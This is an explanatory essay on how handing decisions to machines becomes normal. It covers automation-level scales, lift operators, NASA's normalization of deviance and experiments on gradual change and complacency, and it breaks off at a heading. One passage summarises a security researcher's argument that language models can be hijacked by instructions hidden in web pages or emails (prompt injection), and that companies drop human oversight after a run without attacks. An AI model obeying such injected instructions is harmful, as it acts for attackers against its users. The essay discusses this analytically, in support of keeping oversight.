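# How delegating decisions to automated systems becomes normal

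## What does it mean for handing decisions to machines to become normal?

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system make it when a person otherwise would. For example, software refuses a loan application, an autopilot lands an airliner in fog, or a program picks which posts a website removes. People once made all of these decisions, and some people in each field believed that only a person should. Delegation has become normal when people no longer have to justify it, and anyone who wants a person to decide instead has to explain why.

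There are two competing accounts of how handing decisions to machines becomes normal. In the first, people compared the machine with the human, found the machine safer or cheaper, and openly switched. In the second, practice shifted a little at a time and people got used to each shift, but nobody made that comparison for the change as a whole. Distinguishing the two accounts requires some terms, many of them from the engineers and psychologists who study how people work with machines.

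### Advising, deciding and carrying out

A decision involves finding the options, recommending one, making the final choice, and carrying it out. Decision authority is the power to make the final choice. A machine can do the other jobs without taking over that power.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on steering undersea vehicles remotely, proposed a ten-level scale from full human control to full automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. The table below applies the scale to a household that needs a new electricity tariff because its contract is running out. Its steps follow a shorter version that Sheridan wrote for pilots and air traffic controllers in *Automation as alien* (2014), with level 9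 of the original scale restored.

| Level | What happens | Who decides | Who makes the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer compares suppliers without help | Customer | Customer |
| 2 | A program lists the tariffs on offer | Customer | Customer |
| 3 | The program ranks them | Customer | Customer |
| 4 | The program recommends one | Customer | Customer |
| 5 | The program recommends one and switches if the customer clicks "yes" | Customer | Program |
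| 6 | The program announces a switch and makes it in 14 days unless the customer objects | Program, subject to veto | Program |
| 7 | The program switches and always tells the customer afterwards | Program | Program |
| 8 | The program switches and tells the customer only on request | Program | Program |
| 9 | The program switches and determines for itself whether to tell the customer | Program | Program |
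| 10 | The program switches and ignores the customer | Program | Program |

Engineers call level 5 a human in the loop, meaning nothing takes effect until a person approves it. Many AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps, ask for permission in this way. At level 6, silence counts as consent, so the tariff changes even if the customer spends the fortnight on holiday and decides nothing.

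Critics complained that the scale didn't tell designers which level to choose, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that this was never its purpose. A bigger limitation for the present subject is that the scale describes how a system is formally set up, which can differ from how people use it. A customer who has clicked "yes" to every tariff recommendation for six years without reading one is formally at level 5, but her tariffs would have been the same at level 7. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how this could happen with capable AI systems. Users see a system perform well in some field, begin to defer to it, and so give it an informal authority that no rule granted. The paper adds that a system can hide where control lies, because its provider may keep more influence over it than the public knows. That would matter a good deal in the tariff example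 if suppliers paid the program's owner a commission.

### Three ways a norm can end

A human-authority norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, that a person must make a certain kind of decision. Suppose a school's handbook requires a teacher to grade every essay. The school's governors can openly repeal that norm by voting to delete the requirement and let a program do the grading. Parents can object before the vote, and the minutes record who voted for the change.

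A rule can also end because people openly break it. A teacher hands her essays to the program although the handbook forbids it, her colleagues find out, and everyone, including the teacher, recognises that she broke the rule. If others follow her and nobody enforces the rule, it loses its force, but people notice this happening.

A norm can also erode gradually. Teachers first use the program to flag spelling mistakes, then to suggest grades for borderline essays, then to suggest grades for all of them, and by the fourth year they sign the suggestions in a batch on Friday afternoon. The handbook still requires a teacher to grade every essay. The signature has become a nominal review, which the rules require but which rarely tests or changes the outcome. Because nobody voted on the change or complained about it, erosion is hard to prove and fairly easy to allege. Anyone who claims it happened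 needs the original wording of the norm and some evidence of what people did at several dates.

Erosion is a creeping change. Each step is small enough that it doesn't seem worth a fight. People judge each step against last term's practice and forget the practice of four years ago. And nobody ever puts the whole change up for decision. This last condition separates creeping change from ordinary gradual change. A city that announces a ten-year programme of driverless trains also moves in small steps, and its passengers also get used to them, but the city published its plan, so opponents had something to oppose. Inside organisations, creeping change is close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

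*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme form of this process, in which people keep formal authority but lose effective influence and any realistic way to regain it. The paper also acknowledges that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, and that depending on a system does not have to end in disempowerment. The word "creeping" describes how a change happens, so judging whether the result is bad requires a separate argument.

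### The people who stay at the controls

Automation changes what a person can do with the final say, even when they keep it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) states that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity."

One such change is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Over-reliance is closely related, and Sheridan's example of it is the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The automatic throttle had switched to a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three crew members he mentions noticed, and the aircraft slowed and sank until it hit a sea wall. The accident report listed reliance on automation among the causes, along with workload, fatigue and expectancy.

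Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that experienced operators may lose their skill at running a plant after years of watching it run automatically.

Bainbridge's "irony of automation" is that the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable, automates every task that can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest. That includes taking over when the automatic system fails, when the process behaves strangely and calls for more skill than usual. Until then the operator's job is to watch, and Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot keep visual attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need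 a human, may need the largest investment in training. In the same year, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine very high responsibility with "very little to do."

### The passenger lift

It was once normal for a lift to have a trained operator, who stood in the car, brought it level with each floor by hand, and opened and shut the doors. Today the passenger presses a button, and hardly anyone thinks of a lift as a machine that makes decisions.

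Inventors were patenting lifts that needed no operator decades before New York's lift operators went on strike in 1945. A popular story says the strike brought the city to a halt and led the industry to get rid of operators. One retelling, *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*, wrongly says manufacturers started work on driverless lifts only after the strike. Lee Gray, an architectural historian who has gone through the patents for the trade magazine Elevator World, begins *The History of Operatorless Elevators* in 1886, when a Boston engineer, John H. Clark, applied to patent a lift that ran for as long as the rider held down a button. By 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington had designed a lift with one button per floor that needed only a single push per trip. Cyprien Mailloux's patents of 1895 were for lifts that "unskilled persons" could work, mainly in private houses.

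In large buildings the operator stayed, and engineers automated the job one task at a time. A patent application that three Otis engineers filed in 1925, which Gray quotes in Elevator World, lists the stages. At first the operator controlled starting, stopping, direction and acceleration. Then the machinery took over the rate of acceleration, then exact levelling at the landing, then how far ahead of a floor to begin slowing down. Under another Otis design from February of that year, the operator only pressed the floor buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car. In May, twenty years before the strike, the same three men applied to patent a version with no operator.

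Owners could save on wages by buying automatic lifts. Gray (2023) cites a 1927 Otis estimate that two lifts running around the clock needed four operators, at a total of about $4,000 a year. A 1926 trade article praised the automatic lift because it "never loafs in the hallways." Owners could also use "dual control," with an operator at rush hours and push buttons for the rest of the day. But the busiest buildings mostly did not use driverless lifts. Riders still had to work the doors themselves, which Gray suggests may have been because the power doors of the time did not seem safe without an attendant.

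The public probably resisted too, but the evidence is patchier than the retellings suggest. For the early years, it consists of remarks like the one Gray made on the radio to Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, that people stepped in, looked around for the operator and walked straight back out. The broadcast cites no document for this. The 1950s are better covered. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, another article by Gray, quotes The New Yorker's 1954 report on a Manhattan lift that played recorded instructions to its riders. The magazine called the voice a temporary device to win acceptance for self-service lifts, of which the public "remains leery." It also reported that operators would go on running most of the new automatic lifts until owners felt sure that tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Otis brought out its own talking system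 in 1955. The companies thus expected to have to accustom people to the machine and spent money on doing so. Nobody seems to have measured how many riders were afraid. The accounts come from a humorous magazine piece, firms with equipment to sell, and unions with jobs to protect. For example, the president of a Chicago local told tenants in 1953 that operators prevented robberies and even murders, according to a newspaper clipping kept by the Pessimists Archive.

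The strike certainly happened, and the chronology in Joshua Freeman's *Working Class New York* records that it tied up Manhattan in September 1945. On its fifth day, a cable in the Timaru Herald, *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945), reported that thousands of workers were idle, that both sides were willing to accept arbitration, and that Mayor La Guardia put the cost to employers and workers at millions of dollars. Henn gives far larger figures, one and a half million office workers kept from work and $100 million in lost taxes, but no source for them. A brief cable from the middle of the strike cannot refute these figures, but they should not be repeated as fact.

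It is harder to say whether the 1945 strike hastened automation. Operators had already struck for weeks in 1936, according to Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society*. In 1943, a walkout by 250 operators and mechanics stopped all 195 lifts at Rockefeller Center just as 28,000 people were about to go home, according to a press report in the Pessimists Archive. In a thesis on the 1945 strike, Parziale (2021) looks for its consequences in labour law, especially the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress passed in 1947 to restrict unions. Owners who had lived through these stoppages could plausibly have become keener on push-button lifts, but proof would have to come from their records, and the retellings cite none.

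The job then disappeared within about a generation. A newspaper report of November 1963, reposted by Realtime1960s as *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, gives a union president's count of 35,000 operators in New York in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963. It also reports that the Empire State Building's management expected to recover the $2 million cost of 58 automatic lifts within five years by dismissing 65 operators, a saving of roughly $6,000 per operator per year. The economist James Bessen later found that automation had eliminated only this one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). By 1984, lifts without operators had become so normal that an essayist in The Christian Science Monitor warned readers they might find it hard to believe lifts had ever had them.

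Automating lifts did passengers no harm that anyone now wants undone, though thousands of operators lost their jobs. This is partly because passengers still choose the floor, as they always did. The machine mostly took over execution, along with some minor decisions such as which car answers a call. A lift can also fail safely by stopping, so nobody needs to keep skilled operators in reserve for emergencies. Bainbridge made the same distinction in her paper between systems that can shut themselves down simply and cheaply and those like aircraft, which someone or something has to keep flying. The change is also reversible if owners are willing to pay for operators. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *When You Need a Lift* reported that operators still worked in a few buildings whose owners liked having them.

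The case partly fits each account of how delegation becomes normal. Owners decided openly, knowing the figures, and the unions fought them in public. But each owner was deciding for one building, not whether lifts in general should have drivers. Riders got used to the change, helped by a recorded voice that manufacturers had installed for that purpose. Lifts are a mild case, and whether anyone decided on the change or people just got used to it is a more pressing question when a machine refuses credit or flies a plane.

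## What is normalization of deviance, and does it fit delegation to machines?

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals that should have held it in. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that gas was eroding these seals.

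The official inquiry blamed managers at NASA and Thiokol. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, they first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan, who had studied corporate misconduct, expected to find "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind," as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She then checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures. All three were "completely in accordance with NASA rules," according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her research by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The commissioners had, for example, taken "waiver" to mean that managers were recklessly waiving requirements, when it was the name of a formal NASA process.

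Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, wrote that managers obeyed every NASA rule for launch decisions from 1977 to the eve of the disaster. She called the launch a mistake, not misconduct, and said she had found conformity at work in those years. If she is right, a safety standard can weaken even when everyone follows the rules, and a norm about who makes decisions might weaken in the same way.

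### A standard that moved with each flight

Engineers expected no damage to the O-rings. When the second shuttle flight came back with an eroded seal, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had to decide whether NASA could keep flying. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan described a cycle that they went through again and again:

1. A returning booster shows a signal of danger, such as an eroded seal.
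2. The group officially acknowledges the danger.
3. It reviews the evidence.
4. It officially accepts the risk.
5. NASA launches the next shuttle.

When more damage turned up, the group compared it with the damage it had accepted last time, and no longer with the original expectation of no damage. Vaughan thinks the first acceptance was the critical one, because every later review could treat it as a precedent. One manager told her that after accepting a first anomaly, "You can't go back." Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, report that 14 of the 24 flights before the disaster had eroded O-rings.

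Small increases in the damage engineers accept can compound into a large one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at each review they accept 10% more damage than at the last. After eight reviews the limit has roughly doubled, and after 24 it is 9.85 times the original (1.1 to the power of 24). An engineer who proposed that whole increase at once would presumably have met strong resistance, but nobody has to propose it when the limit rises 10% at a time. The real damage did not grow so smoothly, and some flights came back with none.

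The Thiokol engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had themselves assessed the O-rings before earlier flights and repeatedly recommended accepting the risk, so managers were not simply overruling worried engineers during these years.

### Warnings that did not look like warnings

Every shuttle flight came back with something wrong. The design was new, the parts came from many manufacturers, and ground tests could not reproduce all the conditions of flight. In 1981 NASA issued a document called "The Acceptable Risk Process," which set out how to judge the remaining risks before each launch. An anomaly was therefore not alarming in itself. Vaughan argues that the O-ring signals also came in forms that made them easy to discount.

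Some signals were mixed. Engineers would trace the damage to a cause, which could be as minor as a piece of lint on a seal, and correct it, and then several flights would return without damage. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. In January 1985, a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of about 20°F (−7°C) and returned with the worst O-ring damage so far. Engineers suspected the cold, but they had no evidence for this and did not expect another such cold spell in Florida, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data.

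By mid-1985 the signals had become routine, with erosion on every flight. The engineers had adopted a new procedure to make sure the O-rings were positioned correctly. The procedure also made erosion more likely, so when erosion appeared as predicted, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint. They also believed that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed.

The shuttles also kept returning safely, which was reassuring but proved less than it seemed to. Suppose every flight has the same independent chance of disaster, *p*. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*) to the power of 24, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 11.7%. So 24 flights without a loss are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

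In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, reported that estimates of the shuttle's failure rate ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to as low as 1 in 100,000 among NASA management. If the engineers were right, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 79% of the time, so the safe flights gave little reason to prefer management's figure. They were even weaker evidence that the Challenger launch would be safe, because the forecast was colder than for any previous flight.

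### The schedule and the hierarchy

Two further causes explain why nobody stopped the cycle, one of which Vaughan calls the culture of production. NASA had won Congress over by presenting the shuttle as a kind of bus that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and other cargo. Continued funding then depended on keeping to the schedule. After the fourth flight NASA declared the shuttle "operational," and engineers could no longer interrupt flights to run developmental tests. They also had to support their recommendations with numbers, so a bad feeling about the joint was not enough to hold up a launch as long as the numbers they had suggested that the boosters were safe.

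Her other cause is structural secrecy, in which an organisation's structure obscures how serious a problem is even though nobody is hiding it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and Vaughan, in *System Effects*, points out that the upper levels depended on the project engineers for their information. NASA's safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* also states that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings. But the commission mainly attributed this to individual managers failing to pass information on, and NASA moved the managers responsible or let them retire early. If Vaughan is right, their successors were likely to have the same trouble.

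All of these causes played a part on the evening before the launch, when 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. But their charts also included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F and data showing trouble on a launch at 75°F. Some of the charts came from presentations in which the engineers had recommended launching. NASA's managers challenged the analysis, as the rules encouraged them to do, and asked for quantitative proof that the engineers did not have. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 36°F (2°C). Vaughan concludes that everyone on the call applied the usual rules to a situation those rules did not suit.

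### The same pattern with Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck and damaged the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings. The design specifications did not allow for foam strikes, yet foam may have come loose on every mission. After the first incident, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and they came to classify new strikes as "in-family," meaning within their existing experience. The Board compared that experience to "an elastic waistband" because it stretched to fit each larger deviation. In October 2002 the biggest foam strike so far damaged part of a booster, and managers gave it a lower status than earlier incidents of the same type.

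By then NASA had flown 87 missions since Challenger without a major incident. For 87 flights, the calculation used above for 24 gives an upper limit of about 3.4% on the risk per flight, and a vehicle with that much risk would still be very dangerous. NASA stopped flights, sometimes for months, to correct faults that clearly threatened a shuttle, such as wiring malfunctions, but it kept flying with ambiguous faults that the shuttle seemed to survive. Before both accidents, managers asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal requirement was to prove that it was safe.

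The Columbia report is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Board's staff and wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. She also notes differences between the accidents. NASA had planned from the design stage to replace damaged heat-resistant tiles, so it treated foam damage as a maintenance matter from the first flight. Engineers also left no trail of increasingly anxious memos about foam, as they had about the O-rings. Perhaps foam strikes needed little normalizing, since NASA had half expected the damage all along.

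Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon and others, who found that staff reported fewer and fewer anomalies over the missions leading up to each accident. Dillon's group attributed this to normalization. Reports could also have fallen because engineers had fixed the faults, although the group thought this less likely.

### Two neighbouring theories

The engineers Vaughan studied accepted each deviation in an official review, but drift can happen without one. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) described workers as free to vary how they do a job within three limits. Beyond the first the organisation loses money, beyond the second the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers' efforts to avoid financial loss and workers' efforts to avoid exhaustion both tend to move work towards the third limit, and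 people may not know where that limit is until they cross it.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook calls what went wrong practical drift. Each unit had slowly replaced the written procedures with local habits that worked better day to day. This caused no trouble until the units had to act together, each assuming that the others still followed the procedures.

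At NASA the official standard changed and people kept to it, whereas in Snook's case the written rules stayed the same and practice drifted away from them. Delegation can happen either way. A bank might revise its policy every year to let software approve slightly larger loans, which would resemble NASA's reviews. Or it might leave the policy alone while its loan officers gradually stop reading the applications. The school from the previous section has drifted in Snook's sense, because its handbook still requires teachers to grade essays that a program now grades. Rasmussen's model may explain why such changes tend to go in one direction, since accepting the machine's answer saves the employer money and the employee effort.

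Later writers often use "normalization of deviance" for both patterns. Sedlar and colleagues, for example, define it in terms of people repeatedly departing from standard procedures without consequences. This definition leaves out Vaughan's most surprising finding, that the people at NASA were following procedure.

### Is it only hindsight?

Critics object that people apply the concept only after they know the outcome. Engineers working on a new machine have to revise their expectations as results come in. People call the decision to accept an anomaly learning if nothing bad follows, but normalization of deviance if the machine later explodes. Feynman compared flying with known faults to playing Russian roulette, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that this comparison was possible only in hindsight. A Russian roulette player knows that the next shot may kill him, and NASA's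 staff did not see the risk that way.

To guard against hindsight, Vaughan reconstructed NASA's decisions in chronological order so that she could see each one as insiders had seen it. The Board tried to do the same. She also warns that, after Columbia, people tend to overlook the mistakes NASA's earlier reforms had prevented.

Her work and the Board's report suggest a way to tell learning from normalization before an accident. Engineers who are learning find out why a part behaves unexpectedly, then deliberately change the standard. With the O-rings and the foam, the Board found that engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why." They relied on past success instead of the missing tests, and an outsider could have noticed this in 1985 or 2002.

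I think this reply answers the charge that the distinction is imaginary. It does not show how often normalization ends badly, because researchers usually start from a disaster and look backwards. Vaughan says that less is known about organisations that began to normalize deviance and then reversed it. The 33 papers that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed do not settle the question, since most of the literature is conceptual.

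### From rocket boosters to decision authority

The theory fits delegation well in two ways. People treat a run of success as proof, and they judge the next step against the last one. Imagine an insurance office where a clerk checks every claim that a program has approved. After a month without problems, the manager has her check half of them, and after another such month, a tenth. If her last 24 randomly chosen checks found no mistakes, the program could still be wrong about 12% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the shuttle. Laboratory experiments can test whether people overlook changes that arrive in small steps, which the shuttle histories alone cannot establish.

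The security researcher Johann Rehberger (2025) applies Vaughan's idea to AI products. Language models do not always follow their instructions, and an attacker can take control of one by hiding new instructions in a web page or email that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies still let the output of these models trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, Rehberger argues, companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and relax their guard or drop human oversight.

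This argument relies on an analogy, not on measurements of how companies behave, but the analogy is a good one. A record without failures is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle. The calculation above assumes that failures happen by chance, whereas an attacker can wait until a system controls something worth stealing. Rehberger objects to trusting unreliable output, so his objection would be much weaker if the models became reliable and hard to attack, though some people would still want a person to decide.

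Unlike an O-ring standard, the rule that a doctor must decide on a treatment has no engineering specification. Engineers could compare an eroded seal with a design that predicted no erosion. The doctor's rule sets no minimum time for each case and no expected rate of disagreement with the software. An auditor could count her disagreements, but a low number might mean that she has stopped thinking or that the software is usually right. Two honest observers could therefore disagree about whether anyone at a hospital has departed from the norm.

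Such a norm may also erode without ever causing an accident. Sedlar and colleagues describe a pattern in which people carry on until an outsider intervenes or something goes wrong. Challenger's destruction led to a public inquiry, and Vaughan could draw on 160 interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material, by Aerossurance's count. If a bank's loan officers gradually stop deciding, there may never be an event that gives anyone a reason to investigate, and the software may even make better decisions than they did.

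Success also means something different in the two cases. NASA wanted to know about safety, and a safe landing was weak evidence of it. A thousand accurate loan decisions are evidence that the software is accurate, which should persuade people who wanted a loan officer only because they thought a human would make fewer mistakes. But that evidence doesn't help an applicant who wanted someone to hear her explanation, or someone to hold responsible for the refusal.

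Sedlar and colleagues reviewed only high-risk industries because they thought motives and consequences would probably differ in fields without obvious physical danger, such as finance and retail. Vaughan's theory therefore applies most directly to automation in aircraft, where a bad decision can kill people and investigators examine what went wrong. Applying it to credit or content moderation relies on a looser analogy.

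## What do experiments show about people getting used to small steps?

Three things have to happen for habit to weaken the norm that humans should have authority over decisions. People have to accept in small steps a change they would have refused all at once. Anyone who still checks the machine has to check less carefully as it keeps working well. People also have to change their minds about what a machine may decide, because otherwise they are only breaking a rule they still believe in. The best-known experiments deal with the first two, and those on gradual change mostly concern cheating or the weather.

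### Pennies in a jar

One experiment put people in much the same position as the shuttle engineers, who had to approve a little more damage each time. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed 76 people, most of them students, photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the amount. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

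Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before the estimates jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw the same estimates in the last six rounds, but the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. Money hardly explains the approvals, since approving a $14 estimate earned a participant 56 cents but carried a one-in-ten risk of a $5 fine, making it worth about six cents on average.

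In a second study, with 74 people, Gino and Bazerman tested whether participants had come to believe the inflated figures. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting, participants estimated the contents of the jar themselves and earned money only if they came close. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14, higher than the abrupt group's $10.23 but far below the $14 that the gradual group's members had just approved 43% of the time.

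A direct replication that Bazerman later took part in did not confirm the result of a representative study from the paper. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report who handled the data in their joint papers, he wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he himself never had the raw data.

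Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an academic scandal* describes substantial evidence that Gino and Dan Ariely, another prominent researcher on dishonesty, committed fraud in two studies behind a different article, from 2012. Both deny wrongdoing. This does not show that anything was wrong with the jar data, but the published figures are odd. Only 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, when it first reached $14, yet 61% approved it in round 12, when it was a cent lower. Round 11 was a step of the usual size for this group, so getting used to small steps does not explain why most of them rejected that estimate and then most approved nearly the same amount. Unless someone replicates the experiment, it is not good evidence that people tolerate gradual change.

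### Cheating by degrees

Better evidence comes from *The Slippery Slope* (2015), in which Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied people's own cheating. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one of their four experiments, in which 73 college students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves in cash from an envelope. The students did not know that matching codes on the worksheets and answer sheets would let the researchers work out who had overpaid themselves.

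| Group | Pay per correct answer, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Abrupt | Nothing | Nothing | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

The gradual group cheated at about twice the rate of the others. The rising stakes might explain the difference, but practice at cheating does not, because the constant group also had three chances to cheat for money.

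In another of these experiments, 92 people judged over 50 rounds which side of a screen had more dots, and could profit by giving the wrong answer. Some (the gradual group) got more and more opportunities to cheat as the rounds went on, while others (the abrupt group) got them only in the last five rounds. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed the data and found that 26.1% of the gradual group ended up cheating at every opportunity, compared with 6.5% of the abrupt group. If the groups were equal in size, that is 12 people against 3, which is too few to establish a general law, but the reanalysis gave the same result for a further experiment with 207 people. Ariely is the researcher whom Ethics Unwrapped discusses, but he and Reeck were working with another team's data here, so this part of their paper depends less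 on trust in him.

Welsh's team thinks small offences lead to larger ones because they are easy to excuse, and each excuse makes the next offence easier. Just before the end of the dots task, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed with excuses, such as that picking the wrong side was fine "as long as you tried." In the reanalysis, agreement with these excuses statistically accounted for part of the difference between the groups. But every participant who ended up cheating continuously had started doing so before answering these questions, so the excuses could have followed the cheating rather than caused it.

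Other researchers have found the opposite of a slippery slope. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption if they could do so straight away than if they had first committed minor ones. The payoffs were the same either way, and participants' moral evaluations of the acts did not explain the difference. One possible reason is that working up to a severe act requires doing wrong several times instead of once.

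Gradual change makes people more tolerant in some situations but not in others, so we can't assume that delegation works like the maths test. Delegation can also happen all at once, as when a manager with a large backlog of insurance claims hands all of them to a program in one afternoon. And unlike cheating and bribery, delegation usually isn't wrong, or at least not obviously. A clerk who lets the program settle slightly larger claims this year than last has less to feel guilty about than a student who takes too much cash from an envelope, so she may not need excuses.

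### Forgetting what used to be unusual

People can also accept a gradual change because their baseline shifts and they lose track of where the change started. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. They measured how much people posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. People posted less about an unusual temperature once it had recurred for a few years. The researchers estimated that people based their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier.

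However, the tone of the posts still worsened in unpleasant temperatures that people had stopped remarking on. They had got used to the weather but still disliked it. If delegation works in the same way, a lack of complaints about automated decisions is poor evidence that people approve of them. Weather differs from delegation in that people can't vote to change it, which may be one reason they stop discussing it.

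Presenting data differently can make slow change noticeable again. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people the history of a warming town, either as a graph of winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly, or as a record of whether the local lake froze each year. People who saw the binary lake record judged the effect of climate change to be greater. They also tended to perceive a sudden shift, even though the warming was gradual. The school that lets a program grade essays could keep a similar record of whether a teacher read each essay before signing.

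Reeck and Ariely report a related result from an experiment with 79 people. Participants earned ten times as much for saying there were more dots on the left as for saying there were more on the right. Half of them saw their total earnings as they went along, and 45% of this group ended up cheating continuously, compared with 10% of those who instead saw how often they had answered "left" and "right." The effect is large for such a small change to the screen, but it needs independent replication, especially given the doubts about some of Ariely's other work.

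People's standards can also become stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to sort dots into blue and not blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. In similar tests, people who were shown fewer threatening faces started counting neutral ones as threats, and people who were shown fewer unethical proposals started judging harmless ones to be unethical. The effect persisted even when participants were warned about it or paid to resist it.

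This effect could work for or against human authority when decisions are automated. If serious machine errors become rare, people might treat trivial ones as serious and become less tolerant of the machine. But delegation also makes human decisions rare, so people might stretch their idea of a human decision to include a teacher signing a batch of grades she has not read. The experiments with dots and faces don't establish that either would happen, but the second would explain how a school could sincerely claim that its teachers still grade every essay.

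### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The evidence that people pay less attention to a reliable machine is more direct, because some of the experiments used automated systems. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation: keep a moving target centred, manage the fuel, and supervise an automatic system that was supposed to detect and correct engine faults. When the system missed a fault, participants had to step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

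After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied. The researchers called this complacency, which suggests laziness, but participants who had only the engine display to watch caught failures efficiently whether reliability was constant or not. When people have three jobs to do, it makes some sense to spend less time on the one that seems to be running well without them. An insurance clerk who answers the phone while approving a program's decisions on claims is in a similar position.

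People also pay less attention simply because there is little to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) objected that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. People who answer "no" almost every time get quick at it, and sometimes notice the tool just after pressing the key. When Fleck and Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, the rare-target effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then made the search harder and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. An "undo" button would therefore probably help someone who approves a machine's decisions, but only with errors she notices.

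Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that when targets are rare, people doing visual searches become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas people sorting dots in Levari's experiments become more willing to do so. Rarity alone is therefore not a safe basis for predicting whether a reviewer will overlook a program's mistakes or see mistakes where there are none. Checking an automated decision can involve both searching, as when a clerk looks for a wrong date in a claim file, and judgment, as when she considers whether an explanation sounds honest.

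Falling vigilance does not have to make the overall result worse. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 of a program's decisions and misses errors at the rates that Wolfe's team found. If half of the decisions are wrong, she overlooks 7% of 500 errors, which is 35. If 1% are wrong, she overlooks 30% of 10 errors, which is 3. Her checking is much less thorough in the second case, but customers suffer far fewer errors because the program is better. The weaker checking would matter if the program suddenly got worse while she still expected it to be right.

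### People who drop the machine
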